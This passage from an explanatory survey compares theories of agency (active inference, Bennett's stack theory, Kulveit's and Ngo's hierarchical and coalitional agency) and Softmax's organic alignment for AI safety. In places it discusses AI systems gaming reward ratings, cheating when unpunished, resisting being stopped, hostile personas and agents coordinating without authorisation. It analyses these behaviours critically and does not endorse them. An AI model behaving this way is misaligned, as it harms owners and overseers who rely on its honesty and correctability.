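Even if the mathematics were repaired, a principle that applies to everything might predict very little. Kirchhoff and colleagues raise this worry themselves. Two pendulum clocks hanging from one beam fall into step, with the beam as their Markov blanket, so under the theory each clock infers the other's state. They call this "mere" active inference. They reserve "adaptive" active inference for autonomous systems such as organisms, which, unlike the clocks, use a model of the future consequences of their actions to choose what to do. For example, an animal might keep away from a river because it expects to drown there.

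The distinction is useful, but it provides the explanation that the principle was supposed to provide. To predict what an animal will avoid, a biologist has to know its model and preferences, which are easy to fit to its behaviour afterwards. If a tree-care system fells an oak, a modeller can always propose that it expected to see the tree cut down, but an overseer needs to know that before the system acts.

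A defender could reply that the principle is a language for building models, and that scientists should test the models. For example, two specific accounts of the tree-care system's preferences would make different predictions about its next job. Researchers have used predictive coding, a related theory of how the brain processes its input, to propose explanations of attention and of what people see when each eye receives a different picture. Aguilera and colleagues accept that such theories don't depend entirely on the mathematics they criticise. Kulveit compares the field to physics in the 1920s, when a new theory was still confused but that didn't make it wrong, though he too wonders whether the ambition to explain everything is too bold. If the defender is right, evidence for a successful model supports that model but does little to show that firms or cells are agents.

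### Bennett's limit on layered systems

The theories so far describe how a layer of agents behaves. Bennett asks how much lower layers limit what higher layers can do. His stack theory treats any system as a series of layers, each with its own finite vocabulary of facts that it can bring about.

Suppose the bottom layer of a greenhouse controller can open or close a valve and turn a lamp on or off. A statement is any combination of facts about the valve and lamp that could be true together, and there are nine, including the empty one. A policy is a statement the layer commits to. Its completions are all the statements that include everything in it, including the policy itself. The policy "valve open" has three completions: "valve open", "valve open and lamp on", and "valve open and lamp off". Bennett calls the number of completions the policy's weakness and uses it as his measure of adaptability.

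Each completion becomes a word in the vocabulary of the layer above. With *w* words, that layer can form at most 2ʷ statements, because each word is either in a statement or not. This gives the theorem that Bennett calls the Law of the Stack:

*U* + *C* ≤ 2ʷ

Here *w* is the weakness of the lower layer's policy, and *C* is the number of correct outputs for the upper layer's task. The utility *U* is the number of completions the weakest correct policy has beyond those *C* outputs.

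| Lower layer's policy | Completions | Limit on statements in the layer above | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve open and lamp on | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Valve open | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| No commitment | 9 | 512 | 50 |

The proof is only this counting argument, so it is hard to dispute once someone accepts the definitions. It assumes that the upper layer gets all its words from the lower one and that adaptability means having many options open. It doesn't account for whether the options are good or how much computation it takes to find the right one.

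Bennett applies the theorem to AI systems, which mostly learn in software while the chips and their instruction sets stay fixed. Living things adapt at every level down to the cell. He concludes that living things are more intelligent than present AI, meaning that they need less data and energy to adapt. He allows that language models are arguably ahead of many living things by the more usual standard, performance across many tasks. If he is right, developers who want more efficient AI should also let the lower layers learn, for example with chips that can rewire themselves.

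The theorem gives this conclusion less support than it seems to. It limits the upper layer when the lower one rules out too much, and a lower layer can stay fixed without doing that. A general-purpose chip never changes its instruction set, yet it can run an enormous variety of programs. The limit also grows very fast with the number of completions in the lower layer. Only 100 completions would allow up to about 10³⁰ statements above it, so the conclusion also needs evidence that real AI systems are anywhere near their limit. Bennett proposes suitable experiments, such as keeping a system's task the same while varying which layers can adapt, but he hasn't run them.

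He also connects the theorem to free energy. If all the futures in which a system survives are equally probable under its model, then minimising free energy means keeping as many of them open as possible. Writing *N* for the number of such futures, he derives a minimum for the upper layer's free energy, in bits:

*F* ≥ log₂ *N* − *w*

As stated, this minimum is never above zero. Bennett counts the futures as statements in the upper layer's language, which has at most 2ʷ statements, so log₂ *N* can't exceed *w*. Free energy in his formula is never negative, so a minimum of zero or less adds nothing. To be informative, the result would need a count of possible futures that didn't depend on the lower layer.

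In Bennett's formal version of cancer, a group can act as one only if some policy is acceptable to all its parts, and tighter restrictions on the parts can leave no such policy. Suppose the tree-care firm's diagnosing copies may treat or prune an oak, its scheduling copies may prune or fell it, and its billing copies may fell or treat it. Any two kinds of copy can agree, but all three can't. Bennett suggests, speculatively, that overly tight safety rules could cause the breakdown they are meant to prevent. Letting the diagnosing copies recommend felling would restore agreement, since felling the oak would then be the one policy acceptable to all three.

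## Hierarchical and coalitional theories of agency

In Bennett's example, the tree-care firm's three kinds of copy can't find a policy they all accept, and his theory doesn't cover what happens next. In real groups, the members go on to bargain, vote, threaten one another or split up, and sometimes the group gains at their expense. Jan Kulveit and Richard Ngo both want a theory of agency that covers such conflicts at every level, from the drives inside one mind to a whole country.

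### Kulveit's three conditions

Kulveit's group in Prague, the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, said when it announced its work in 2022 that it wanted a "vertical game theory" for the relations between an agent and its parts. Game theory deals with agents at the same level, such as two firms competing for a customer. A vertical theory would cover cases such as a cult, which becomes a more effective agent by making its members less able to act for themselves, or a team that may compete with its own company for the loyalty of the staff.

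Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), written as a conversation with the AI system Claude, gives three conditions for a theory of hierarchical agency. Agents at every level must be the same type of mathematical object. The theory must be expressive enough for real situations, including those in which a superagent gains agency at its subagents' expense. The objects must also have something like intentions. Beliefs may differ between levels, and one level may have goals about another, as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal.

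Models of voting fail the first condition. They take in agents and produce a decision or a contract. A contract has no beliefs or goals, so it can't vote in a larger group, and the model can't be applied again one level up. For example, if the copies in the tree-care firm vote on a price list, the firm can join a trade association and lobby for lower standards, but the price list can't. Many of these models also describe only how individual preferences combine into collective ones, and leave out how a group reshapes its members. Models of a market and its traders describe influence in both directions, but Kulveit's group found that they allow too narrow a range of interactions. Kulveit thinks active inference comes closer, because it represents nearly everything as beliefs.

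The theory would matter for alignment even with one person and one AI system, because the person may have conflicting wishes. Part of the oak's owner wants its shade, and another part worries about her roof. Aligning a system with her could mean obeying whichever part gives the instructions or finding a compromise between them. The group warned that a system might also press her to give up some of her wishes, because she would be easier to serve with fewer conflicts. Kulveit hopes that a good theory could define what it means for a superagent to be kind to its subagents. This is still a research programme, and in 2024 he knew of no mathematics that met all three conditions.

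Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach in a comment on the group's announcement. He considers aligning one AI with its developers far harder and more lethal than any problem between people, firms or governments, and thinks it requires almost entirely different skills. Kulveit replied that he expects AI capabilities to grow fairly continuously, so that no single system gains a decisive advantage and politics becomes very strange before the most dangerous systems exist. Vertical game theory is worth less if AI advances as quickly as Yudkowsky expects.

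### Ngo's coalitional agency

Ngo published a sketch of his own theory in 2025, after leaving OpenAI to work independently. He had two main objections to treating agents as expected-utility maximisers. First, such an agent keeps its goals separate from its beliefs, but real agents build both from the same concepts, so learning can undermine a goal. An earlier post, *Coalitional agency*, gives the example of a medieval believer whose highest aim is to get his soul into heaven, and who then learns that souls don't exist. Second, real agents also act on habits they learned by trial and error, often before they know why the habits work.

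Active inference handles the first problem better because its goals are a kind of belief. Ngo accepts that expected-utility maximisation is a special case of it, in which the utility of an outcome is the logarithm of its probability. He objects that active inference lets separate agents compete but has the parts of each agent cooperate. The biggest obstacle to a goal is often another goal, so he expects that any goal that can learn will develop ways to avoid or win conflicts. A theory that allows such conflict only between agents treats the level of the individual agent as special.

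In Ngo's alternative, a subagent is a roughly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals within a larger agent. Subagents make decisions through incentive-compatible procedures, in which each does best by being honest. For example, one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece.

Averaging opinions is not incentive-compatible. Suppose two subagents estimate the probability that an oak is hollow, and the whole agent uses the average. If one believes 60% and expects the other to report 20%, it can move the average to 60% by reporting 100%. Ngo would replace the average with a prediction market, where subagents trade shares that pay one point if the oak is hollow. If the price is 0.2 points, the subagent that believes 60% expects to gain 0.4 points per share, so it buys shares and pushes the price up. Subagents that predict well earn points, which give them more influence on later prices.

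He would use auctions to choose actions, because a complicated plan fails unless one subagent controls all its steps. Subagents bid for the right to carry out a plan and collect the reward. A subagent that expects a reward of 10 points and wins with a bid of 12 will lose 2 on average. A commenter pointed out that a subagent might still overbid to mislead its rivals and profit later.

No later observation can show whose values were right, so Ngo proposes voting. He favours a random ballot, which gives each option a probability equal to its share of the vote. This encourages compromise. Suppose one subagent wants to fell an oak and another wants to leave it alone. Each values its favourite option at 1, pruning at 0.7 and the other's favourite at 0. If both vote for their favourites, each has an expected value of 0.5, but if both vote for pruning, each gets 0.7. However, each has an incentive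 to break this deal, because voting for its favourite while the other votes for pruning raises its expected value to 0.85. Ngo adds that bargaining over votes rewards subagents for starting from extreme positions.

Subagents therefore need some way to bind themselves, because no court can enforce a promise inside one mind. *Coalitional agency* tentatively suggests that they could do so by keeping their past selves' commitments, since an agent that breaks those commitments has little reason to expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now. Ngo considers it one of his main research tasks to find out whether agents would really settle on this rule.

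Ngo also acknowledges that a decision procedure has no beliefs or goals by itself, the defect Kulveit found in voting models. He therefore proposes treating the market's prices as the whole agent's beliefs and the results of the vote as its goals. He conjectures that expected-utility maximisers who bargained over how to make decisions would often arrive at roughly this arrangement. He has no proof, and describes the work as vague and tentative.

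### One violin and two sisters

Coalitional agency and standard theory differ most clearly when two agents want something they can't share. Suppose two sisters inherit a violin that they cannot divide or sell. Each assigns a utility of 1 to having it and 0 to not having it.

John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if a group and its members all satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then the group must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains that the Nash bargaining solution instead maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would have without a deal. It is the only solution that is Pareto efficient, treats identical parties alike, doesn't depend on the units of utility, and doesn't change when unchosen options are removed.

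| Decision | Elder's expected utility | Younger's expected utility | Sum with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Sum with equal weights | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to the elder | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Give it to the younger | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Flip a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The product of the sisters' expected utilities ranks the coin flip above giving the violin to either sister. A weighted sum can't, because the flip's score is the average of the scores for the two awards. The sum either ranks one sister's award first or scores all three options equally, in which case the smallest bribe could decide the outcome.

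This preference violates the independence axiom, which requires that a group indifferent between two options stay indifferent when each is mixed with a third in the same proportion. By the product rule, the group is indifferent between the two awards. Mixing the award to the elder half and half with itself leaves it unchanged, while mixing the other award half and half with an award to the elder gives the coin flip. The axiom therefore requires the group to value the award to the elder and the coin flip equally, but their products are 0 and 0.25.

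Scott Garrabrant, whose factored space models appeared earlier, thinks the group is right and the axiom is wrong. Unlike either award, the flip gives each sister a fair chance. He argues that rational agents should be able to commit to values such as fairness through agreements they made beforehand, or even agreements they would have made.

However, the group has to keep to its agreement after the coin lands. Once the elder has won, the product is 0 again, and another flip would raise it to 0.25. A group that reconsidered at every moment would flip forever, and would even pay a small fee for each flip. It can avoid this by choosing a complete plan at the start and judging everything by that plan. But Ngo points out that the sister who loses still has a strong reason to demand another flip.

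Different beliefs can make a deal more attractive. Suppose the elder sister thinks there is an 80% chance of rain and the younger thinks there is a 20% chance. If the elder gets the violin when it rains and the younger gets it when it doesn't, each sister thinks she has an 80% chance of getting it. The AI researcher Andrew Critch proved more generally that in an efficient agreement between agents with different beliefs, each agent's weight changes in proportion to the probability it gave to what happened. If the sisters started with equal weights, rain would change the elder's weight to 80% and the younger's to 20%. Ngo takes this theorem as support for his conjecture, since the agents are in effect betting their influence as they would in a prediction market.

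### Bargaining into a single utility function

Several commenters on Ngo's sketch replied that a sensible group would become an ordinary expected-utility maximiser after all. One argued that two merging AI systems would insist on an efficient deal, in which neither could gain without the other losing, and that mergers with such a deal maximise a weighted sum of the two systems' utilities. In this view the violin is a special case, where the coin selects which maximiser the group becomes. Suppose instead that the sisters inherit money, and each one's utility is the square root of her share of the total. An equal split gives each a utility of 0.71, while flipping a coin for all of it gives each an expected utility of 0.5. Maximising an equally weighted sum of their utilities therefore leads to the equal split, without any lottery.

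Another commenter argued that agents who care only about their expected amount of cake should welcome an indifferent group. Suppose the sisters have six coins to spend, and cake will cost one coin for one of them and two for the other, with each equally likely to get the lower price. If they split the cake equally, each gets two cakes. If they agree in advance to buy only for the sister with the lower price, she gets six, so each expects three.

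Ngo accepted the arithmetic but thought it depended on ideal conditions. Each sister has a reason to misreport her costs, and the one who learns that she will get no cake has a reason to leave. An outsider could also redirect all the group's spending by offering one of them a slight discount. A third commenter suggested that two AI systems could build a successor together, check its code and then hand their resources over to it. Ngo replied that this works only if the code contains an explicit utility function, which a neural network doesn't have. A system might also make itself more demanding before the merger, so that the inspection would confirm its demands.

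A similar dispute arises over Wentworth's market, which has no single ranking of outcomes. The market makes a trade only if no trader objects, so no series of trades can leave any trader worse off by that trader's own standards. The market therefore can't be exploited, which refutes the idea that an agent needs a single utility function to avoid exploitation.

But a group in which everyone has a veto can miss good opportunities. Suppose the sisters run a business that will receive one of two offers, with equal probability. One would give the elder 3 points and take 1 from the younger, and the other would do the reverse. Whichever offer comes, the sister who would lose vetoes it, and they gain nothing. If they had agreed beforehand to accept either offer, each would have expected to gain 1 point. A group that makes enough of these agreements behaves as if it maximised a weighted sum. Wentworth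 and Lorell themselves made a version of this argument in 2023. A group of traders doesn't need a single utility function to avoid exploitation, but it has a reason to acquire one. Ngo's obstacles remain, because the sisters have to foresee the offers, report their gains honestly and enforce the deal against whoever loses.

One critic thought coalitions might collapse more crudely, by picking a random member as dictator. In the violin example, this would be as good as any other fair deal. Ngo replied that it is far from efficient in general, and the money example supports him, because a random dictator gives each sister 0.5 rather than 0.71.

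### Boundaries

Nash's product depends on what each party would have without a deal, and it doesn't distinguish between an advantage that comes from an existing possession and one that comes from a threat. If the elder sister had a 40% chance of keeping the violin anyway, and the younger had no chance, the product would give the elder a 70% chance. She would also get 70% if she had no such claim but could threaten the younger with a loss of 0.4 points.

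In a 2022 essay series, Critch argued that utility theory lacks the concept of a boundary, and that this concept could help settle what should happen when negotiations fail. Each side would leave alone whatever lies within the other's boundary. Each could then bargain from what it already holds, but not from its ability to do harm. Critch defined a boundary as an approximate Markov blanket, divided into active and sensory parts like Friston's. A violation is any influence between the inside and the outside that bypasses the boundary. He measured its size by mutual information.

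This quantity measures how much gets through a boundary, but not whether it should. For example, a surgeon and an attacker both cut through the skin, but the patient agreed only to the surgery. The objection to Friston's theory that most Markov blankets don't surround an agent also applies here. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo suggests another use for boundaries. An organisation tends to decay when every part has a say in every decision, and clear limits on what each subagent decides might prevent this. He offers this as a direction for research rather than a result.

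### What happens when subagents pool their predictions

Some parts of the programme do have theorems. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, which appeared at a major machine-learning conference in 2026, treat an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. As in active inference, the distribution represents both what the agent expects and what it favours. A group combines its members' distributions by multiplying them:

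*P*(*o*) = (1/*Z*) *P*₁(*o*)^β₁ × … × *P*ₙ(*o*)^βₙ

The weights β sum to one, and *Z* normalizes the probabilities so that they do too. The result is another distribution, so the theory meets Kulveit's first condition. A member's welfare is the average of log *P*ᵢ(*o*) over the outcomes the group brings about. A member benefits from joining if this average is higher under the group's distribution than under the member's own.

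Suppose two subagents with equal weights both strongly favour pruning an oak but disagree about the second-best choice.

| Distribution | Prune | Fell | Leave alone | First subagent's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First subagent alone | 90% | 8% | 2% | −0.375 |
| Second subagent alone | 90% | 2% | 8% | −0.458 |
| Multiplied together | 91.8% | 4.1% | 4.1% | −0.360 |
| Simple average | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.417 |

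Multiplying the two subagents' probabilities makes both better off than they were alone, by equal amounts because of symmetry, while averaging them makes both worse off. Lee and colleagues prove that no group can benefit some members without harming others if it uses a simple average, or if there are only two possible outcomes. With two outcomes, the group's probability lies between its members'. If the members lean opposite ways, both lose, and if they lean the same way, the more confident one loses. With three or more outcomes and multiplication, everyone can gain, though for some sets of agents no choice of weights achieves this.

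The gain in the example depends largely on how welfare is defined. The subagents gain because multiplication makes the outcome they both favour more likely. Each would have the highest welfare if the group always pruned, even though its own distribution gives pruning a probability of only 90%. This definition of welfare is reasonable for a network trained to predict text, but less convincing as an account of what a person or firm wants.

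Another theorem, on exploitation, shows that an agent can benefit from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses, even when the split into subagents leaves the group's behaviour unchanged. An overseer who confirmed that a merger was good for the tree-care firm would therefore not know whether it was good for each kind of copy inside it. Lee and colleagues also show that any distribution can be split into any number of distinct subagents, from two upwards. Finding such a split is therefore no evidence that a network contains those subagents, and they caution that the components need not match any circuit or persona in a real model.

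The theory can be applied to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to be helpful seems to make it easier to draw out a hostile character. One theorem states that if training strengthens a benevolent component while the model's overall behaviour hardly changes, and no component that agrees with it loses weight, some opposed component must gain weight. This is almost arithmetic, since something has to offset the strengthened component. The theorem has little bearing on training that is meant to change behaviour a great deal. A related result is that, for a small change to the model, bringing out the hostile component and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than strengthening the benevolent one alone.

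The paper makes part of the coalitional idea precise. But the subagents in its theorems don't lie, bargain or learn about one another, so it leaves out the strategic conflict that Ngo thought was missing from active inference.

### When a group counts as one agent

If a group can have goals that none of its members has, overseers need a way to detect them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that AI agents could form fully automated corporations with beliefs and motives distinct from those of their members. Under Kulveit's informal test, which comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a group counts as an agent if attributing beliefs and goals to it helps to predict what it does. By this test, an ant colony is probably an agent and a crowd in a shopping centre probably isn't.

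Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) formalised this mathematically in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They start with a detailed causal model of the members and look for a simpler one in which the group is a single decision-maker. The simpler model must correctly predict the effects of interventions, such as changing the members' preferences. The group must also adjust its policy to at least some changes in its situation. Without this requirement, any group would count as an agent, because any behaviour is rational for an agent that doesn't care what happens.

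They apply the test to a common type of learning system with two parts. A "critic" predicts the reward for each action, and an "actor" chooses the action with the highest prediction. The actor aims for a high prediction and the critic for an accurate one, so neither aims for the reward itself. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the pair still counts as one agent that maximises reward. An existing method for detecting incentives finds no incentive for either part to manipulate its surroundings, although the pair has one.

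They also prove a first result that rules out collective agency in one case. A group is not an agent in any interesting sense if every member follows a fixed policy whatever the others do, and the simpler model keeps all the information the group's decision depends on. For instance, a row of thermostats responds to temperature, but would keep the same settings if someone rewired the heating to cool the room.

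In a simulation, 1,000 citizens of five countries voted on how much their countries should pollute. The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might. They tested how well a model that treated each country as one agent predicted the new pollution levels, compared with a baseline that always predicted the level from before the change.

| How each country decides | Error when countries are agents | Error of the baseline |
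|---|---|---|
| Highest total utility, with charges that make honesty pay | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The middle vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One citizen, picked at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The first result isn't surprising, because the citizens' utility functions add up to exactly the form the model assumes for a country. The second is more informative, because a country that follows its middle voter need not behave like a single agent. The third is awkward for Ngo, whose random ballot is the same procedure. Lee and colleagues likewise compare the simple average, under which no group can benefit all its members, to a random dictator. Ngo could answer that any model would struggle to predict a random draw, and that he wants the ballot's probabilities as a standard for judging plans, not as a way to pick each action.

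A reviewer of *Hierarchical Agency* doubted that the hierarchy was so important but agreed that researchers need to know when a system of agents counts as a single agent. A good answer might even show that an AI system could safely treat each person as one agent, which would remove the worry that humans consist of many. The reviewer offered a small model in which two players each choose heads, tails or a coin flip. A choice is intentional if some combination of beliefs and utilities would make it the single best option. A player may have good reason to flip if she thinks the other would anticipate a fixed choice. But the pair together has no opponent, and the expected utility of their flips is only an average over fixed choices, so flipping can't be the single best option for the pair, and the pair doesn't act intentionally even though each player does.

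By this standard, the sisters who prefer a coin flip to either award are not one agent, but by Garrabrant's they are a single rational agent. Jørgensen and colleagues' definition allows for such disagreement because it leaves open what counts as rational, and they describe a group that is an agent under one notion of rationality but not under the usual one. An overseer who wants to know whether a cluster of AI systems has become a single agent therefore has to decide first what kinds of rational behaviour to look for.

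### Whether one theory can cover every level

Some critics think coalitional agency exaggerates how often agents have subagents. They argue that if every agent consists of smaller ones, the division never ends. They also point out that a simple chess program can plan well with one fixed way of scoring positions and no subagents. Ngo replied that the division stops at subagents with very limited tasks, such as picking up a cup within the next second. He is willing to describe these subagents in the language of expected utility.

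The same critic thought that successful coalitions stop being coalitions, because strong pressure to perform turns their subagents into parts of a single system with one purpose. A Portuguese man o' war, for example, is a colony of specialised organisms that work together so closely that people mistake it for a single jellyfish. The critic added that the best machine-learning systems are not usually collections of rival agents.

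Ngo favors keeping some rivalry mainly because it protects against plans that look perfect in one subagent's concepts but would fail. Another subagent may know from experience that such plans fail, even if it can't say what is wrong with them. In the earlier example, a second subagent with a slightly different concept of health might have stopped the system from replacing the oak with a plastic copy. Ngo expects this advantage to disappear only for agents that can plan in the real world as precisely as the best programs plan in chess. Neither Ngo nor the critic has tested these views on trained systems. The critic later became less confident that standard probability theory gives a complete account of intelligence, but remained unconvinced that coalitions were the answer.

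Other commenters doubted that agents at different levels are similar enough for one theory to cover them all. One predicted that a scale-free theory would be incomplete, because selection determines how far ahead agents plan and how widely they cooperate. Ants in a colony survive or die together, so they mostly cooperate. Companies can make ten-year investments if no competitor could bankrupt them sooner. But selection of this kind doesn't explain how millions of people work together to build a country and start a space programme. The commenter thought a theory of that would also need to explain how intelligent agents extend their values beyond the cases that shaped them.

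Another commenter argued that evolution makes the individual organism a special level because its parts share a fate, unlike the members of a community. Small groups, where everyone knows everyone else, also work differently from large ones, which need bureaucracies. Language models may have a special level too, since developers normally train each model by itself, on text that individual people wrote. If so, copies of a model that work together would have little training in acting as parts of a whole.

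## Alignment trained and tested in groups of AI systems

Softmax, led by Emmett Shear, the founder of Twitch and a former interim chief executive of OpenAI, wants to train AI systems as members of groups. Its mission statement, *Align to flourish*, describes organic alignment as interdependent individuals coming to share the goal of the whole group's healthy development while still doing different jobs, as liver and muscle cells do in an organism. The comparison has limits, since AI systems lack the genes and common fate that tie cells to a body.

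### Agents that learn among other learners

Softmax puts agents in simple, game-like worlds and trains them by reinforcement learning. This is hard because the other agents are learning too. An agent may learn to fetch water because nobody else does, then find the job worthless once three others have learned it. Softmax concludes in *research that inspires us*, its annotated reading list, that agents have to learn how to learn, because repeating what worked before isn't enough when the surroundings keep changing.

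Softmax plans to start with small groups of agents that learn to align with one another. Each successful group would then act as one larger agent, and the behaviour of these larger agents would become the training ground for more capable ones. It hopes to repeat the cycle until the agents can enter organic alignment with humans. The mission statement reports no results from any of these stages.

It doesn't specify the reward either, although how to interpret any cooperation depends heavily on it. If all the agents in a group receive one team score, each agent's objective is already the group's success, so the training directly rewards cooperation. If each agent receives its own score, cooperation is a more interesting result, but it may last only as long as it raises the agents' individual scores. Specialised roles are similarly hard to interpret. *alignment first intelligence later* describes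 Softmax simulations in which each agent's role supports a collective "greater whole", but agents that pursued only their own scores would also spread out into different roles if crowded roles earned lower scores.

Softmax also runs games for the public. *Train, eval, test, repeat* invites people to work with a coding agent to write a program that plays in a league, and to improve it after each match. Players compete for rank, and anyone can publish a new game with its own graders. The company says that skills such as cooperation and negotiation "carry into the real world", but the page gives no evidence for this. A high rank shows that a player does well against the others in its league, and in a game that rewards bluffing, it might reflect skill at deception.

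### The red and blue buttons

*Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026) uses a game that had spread on Twitter to explain what Softmax wants agents to learn. Everyone presses either a red button or a blue one. If more than half press blue, everyone lives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red live. The table shows how many people die in a five-player game, depending on which button the fifth player presses.

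| Other players who press blue | Deaths if the fifth presses red | Deaths if the fifth presses blue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 (the fifth player) |
| 1 | 1 | 2 (including the fifth player) |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. If the players care only about their own survival, this game has two kinds of equilibrium. When everyone presses red, anyone who switched to blue would die. When a majority presses blue, everyone lives, so nobody can do better. In every other outcome, some people die who would have lived if they had pressed red. Red also weakly dominates blue, meaning that pressing red is never worse for the player and is sometimes better.

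Agarwal considers this reasoning valid but badly incomplete. People who want everyone to live should vote with the majority, so they need to know what sort of population they are in. The most people die when the vote splits roughly in half. If the game were repeated and one colour usually won, people could safely choose that colour.

Mistakes do less harm when people have settled on blue. Suppose 1,000 people have agreed on a colour and 5% of them press the wrong button. About 50 people die if the agreed colour was red, and nobody dies if it was blue. But blue fails much more badly if support for it declines, since 490 people die when 49% press it.

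Agarwal also says that the argument for red holds even for people who value others' lives above their own, because a single vote rarely decides the result. But if the five rows of the table are equally likely, the average number of deaths is 0.6 with either button. A player who counts every life equally then has no reason to prefer red, and one who puts other people first should press blue. In a larger population, a deciding vote is rarer but saves more people. With 1,000 other players and every possible number of blue votes equally likely, a blue vote has a 1 in 1,001 chance of being decisive and saving 500 people, and a 500 in 1,001 chance of killing the voter without saving anyone. The expected number of lives saved therefore equals the expected number lost. Red is better only for someone who has reason to expect blue to lose.

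When people put the question to AI models, those that answered quickly often chose blue. Models that reasoned at length, or had been trained heavily on formal problems, more often chose red and cited the dominance argument. Agarwal doesn't treat this as conclusive, because small changes in wording change the answers. The proposed explanation is that quick answers follow social habits learned from human text, while training on mathematics and code teaches a model to ignore the framing and optimise.

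Agarwal proposes "Reinforcement Learning from Social Evolution" as a remedy. It would reward agents for reasoning well about other agents and for finding forms of cooperation that last even when incentives discourage them. The agents would practise bargaining, building a reputation, making binding commitments and repairing trust. Agarwal argues that models had read plenty of code but became much better programmers once they trained in environments that ran their programs and checked the results, so reading about cooperation may not be enough either.

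The comparison is weakest on the most important point, which is how to measure success. Programs can be checked with tests, but no similar test shows whether an agent has cooperated well. Someone has to design a score, and the agents will learn to do whatever raises it, just as the tree-care system learned to do whatever raised its owner's ratings of photographs.

### From trade to care

Softmax expects AI systems' care to extend to humans because humans and AI systems would depend on each other. The reading list calls simple cooperation through trade "the seed of care", which can grow into full alignment. People and their institutions would belong to the same group as the agents, so agents that had learned to value their group's health would value people too. Agarwal adds that even a single dominant AI system would have to live alongside humans, governments and any agents it created.

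An AI system can also trade with someone for years without coming to care about them. Suppose a tree-care system gains 3 points from each honest job, or 5 points from cheating the owner once, after which she never hires it again. If the chance of another job after each honest one is *p*, staying honest earns 3/(1 − *p*) points on average, which is more than cheating earns whenever *p* is above 40%. A system that cares about the owner and one that has only learned this calculation will behave identically until *p* falls below 40%, so training in which cooperation always earns more can't distinguish them.

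To tell them apart, researchers would have to test agents where cheating would benefit them and nobody can punish it. The tests would also have to include people, who are slower than the agents' training partners and may have nothing the agents need. The least supported step in the company's case is the claim that care learned among AI agents extends to humans. Neither the mission statement nor Agarwal's essay reports such a test or any other evidence for it.

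Better cooperation within a group of AI systems could even make things worse for people outside it. Agarwal's own list of what cooperative species have done includes slavery and factory farming, both of which required extensive cooperation among those who benefited. One critic of Softmax worried that organically aligned AI systems would come to see humans as parasites on the group. The company's stated aim is alignment among "all people, both human and digital", but this aim doesn't specify how to achieve that alignment. In a simulated world with only AI agents, no reward depends on how they treat humans. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that many agents had coordinated without authorisation in a real incident.

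Shear accepts that organic alignment is never finished. Every agent has to keep aligning itself, and each step can go wrong, so he thinks a group also needs something like an immune system. He compares the failures of organic alignment to cancer and those of top-down control to coups. In his terms, an AI system that tried to grow without limit would already be cancerous. But an immune system offers little protection if one rogue system can do more damage than thousands of loyal ones can prevent.

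### Tools or beings

In a podcast released in November 2025, Shear debated Séb Krier, who leads policy development on artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures* (2025), they disagreed over whether alignment through control and instruction-following, the alternative to organic alignment, is fundamentally flawed, and over what changes if advanced AI systems are better understood as beings with their own values. Softmax's *Media* page also lists the moral status of such systems as a subject of the debate, since a being may have interests that a tool doesn't.

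a16z's *Emmett Shear on Building AI That Actually Cares* (2025) summarises Shear's view that steering an AI system like a tool could be catastrophic if it is really a being. He wants systems that care about people and can therefore refuse harmful requests. The mission statement also argues that control works until the rules or orders are wrong, and that a more intelligent system is more likely to know better than its controller. Control would therefore work better on weaker systems, where it is less needed.

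An obedient tree-care system would cut down a healthy oak if its owner ordered it to do so out of spite. A system that cared about her and her neighbours might refuse. But the system from the earlier example, which preferred a plastic copy of the oak, would also refuse to stop if it trusted its own judgement over the owner's. The freedom to refuse makes a system safer only if its values are already good, and developers can't yet check that reliably. This is the best reason to keep treating AI systems as tools for now, and it holds even if they could be beings. A compromise between the positions would let a system decline an order but never resist being switched off.

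Agarwal accepts that obedience to operators and shutdown matter, but wants something broader. People's values change, and a system loyal to the preferences of 2026 would serve their descendants badly. Agarwal compares this to a married couple who consult only their vows as they understood them on their wedding day. An aligned system would stay open to correction from a changing network of people and institutions. But AI systems would belong to that network too, so they could help change the values they are supposed to follow.

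Critics also doubt Softmax's appeal to nature. Evolution has no designer who could have imposed control from above, so the frequency of organic alignment in nature doesn't show that it works better than control. Control also isn't always as rigid as Softmax suggests. Some proposals use AI systems to help people supervise stronger ones, which is meant to let supervision improve along with the systems.

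In October 2026 Shear and David Bloomin returned to these questions in two essays, which Softmax's *Writing* page describes briefly. "Origins of Trust" starts from the claim that every alignment plan ends with AI systems that people trust, and contrasts two theories of where this trust comes from. "The Field of AI Alignment" compares the main approaches by their assumptions, their researchers and funders, and their weakest points.

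### Teams of individually aligned models

Companies already use teams of agents that developers aligned one at a time. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such teams stay aligned. They define an AI organisation as a group of language-model agents that have different roles, communicate, and work towards a common goal.

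The researchers built two kinds of groups of AI agents. A consultancy of specialised agents advised simulated clients on ten business problems, each based on a major recent enforcement action by a US federal agency. In every case the most profitable plan would harm individuals or society. A software team, made up of a project manager and several programmers, had to write programs of four to six files. One was a news recommendation system meant to attract as many views as possible while spreading little misinformation. Each software task was designed to have two goals that no solution could fully achieve together.

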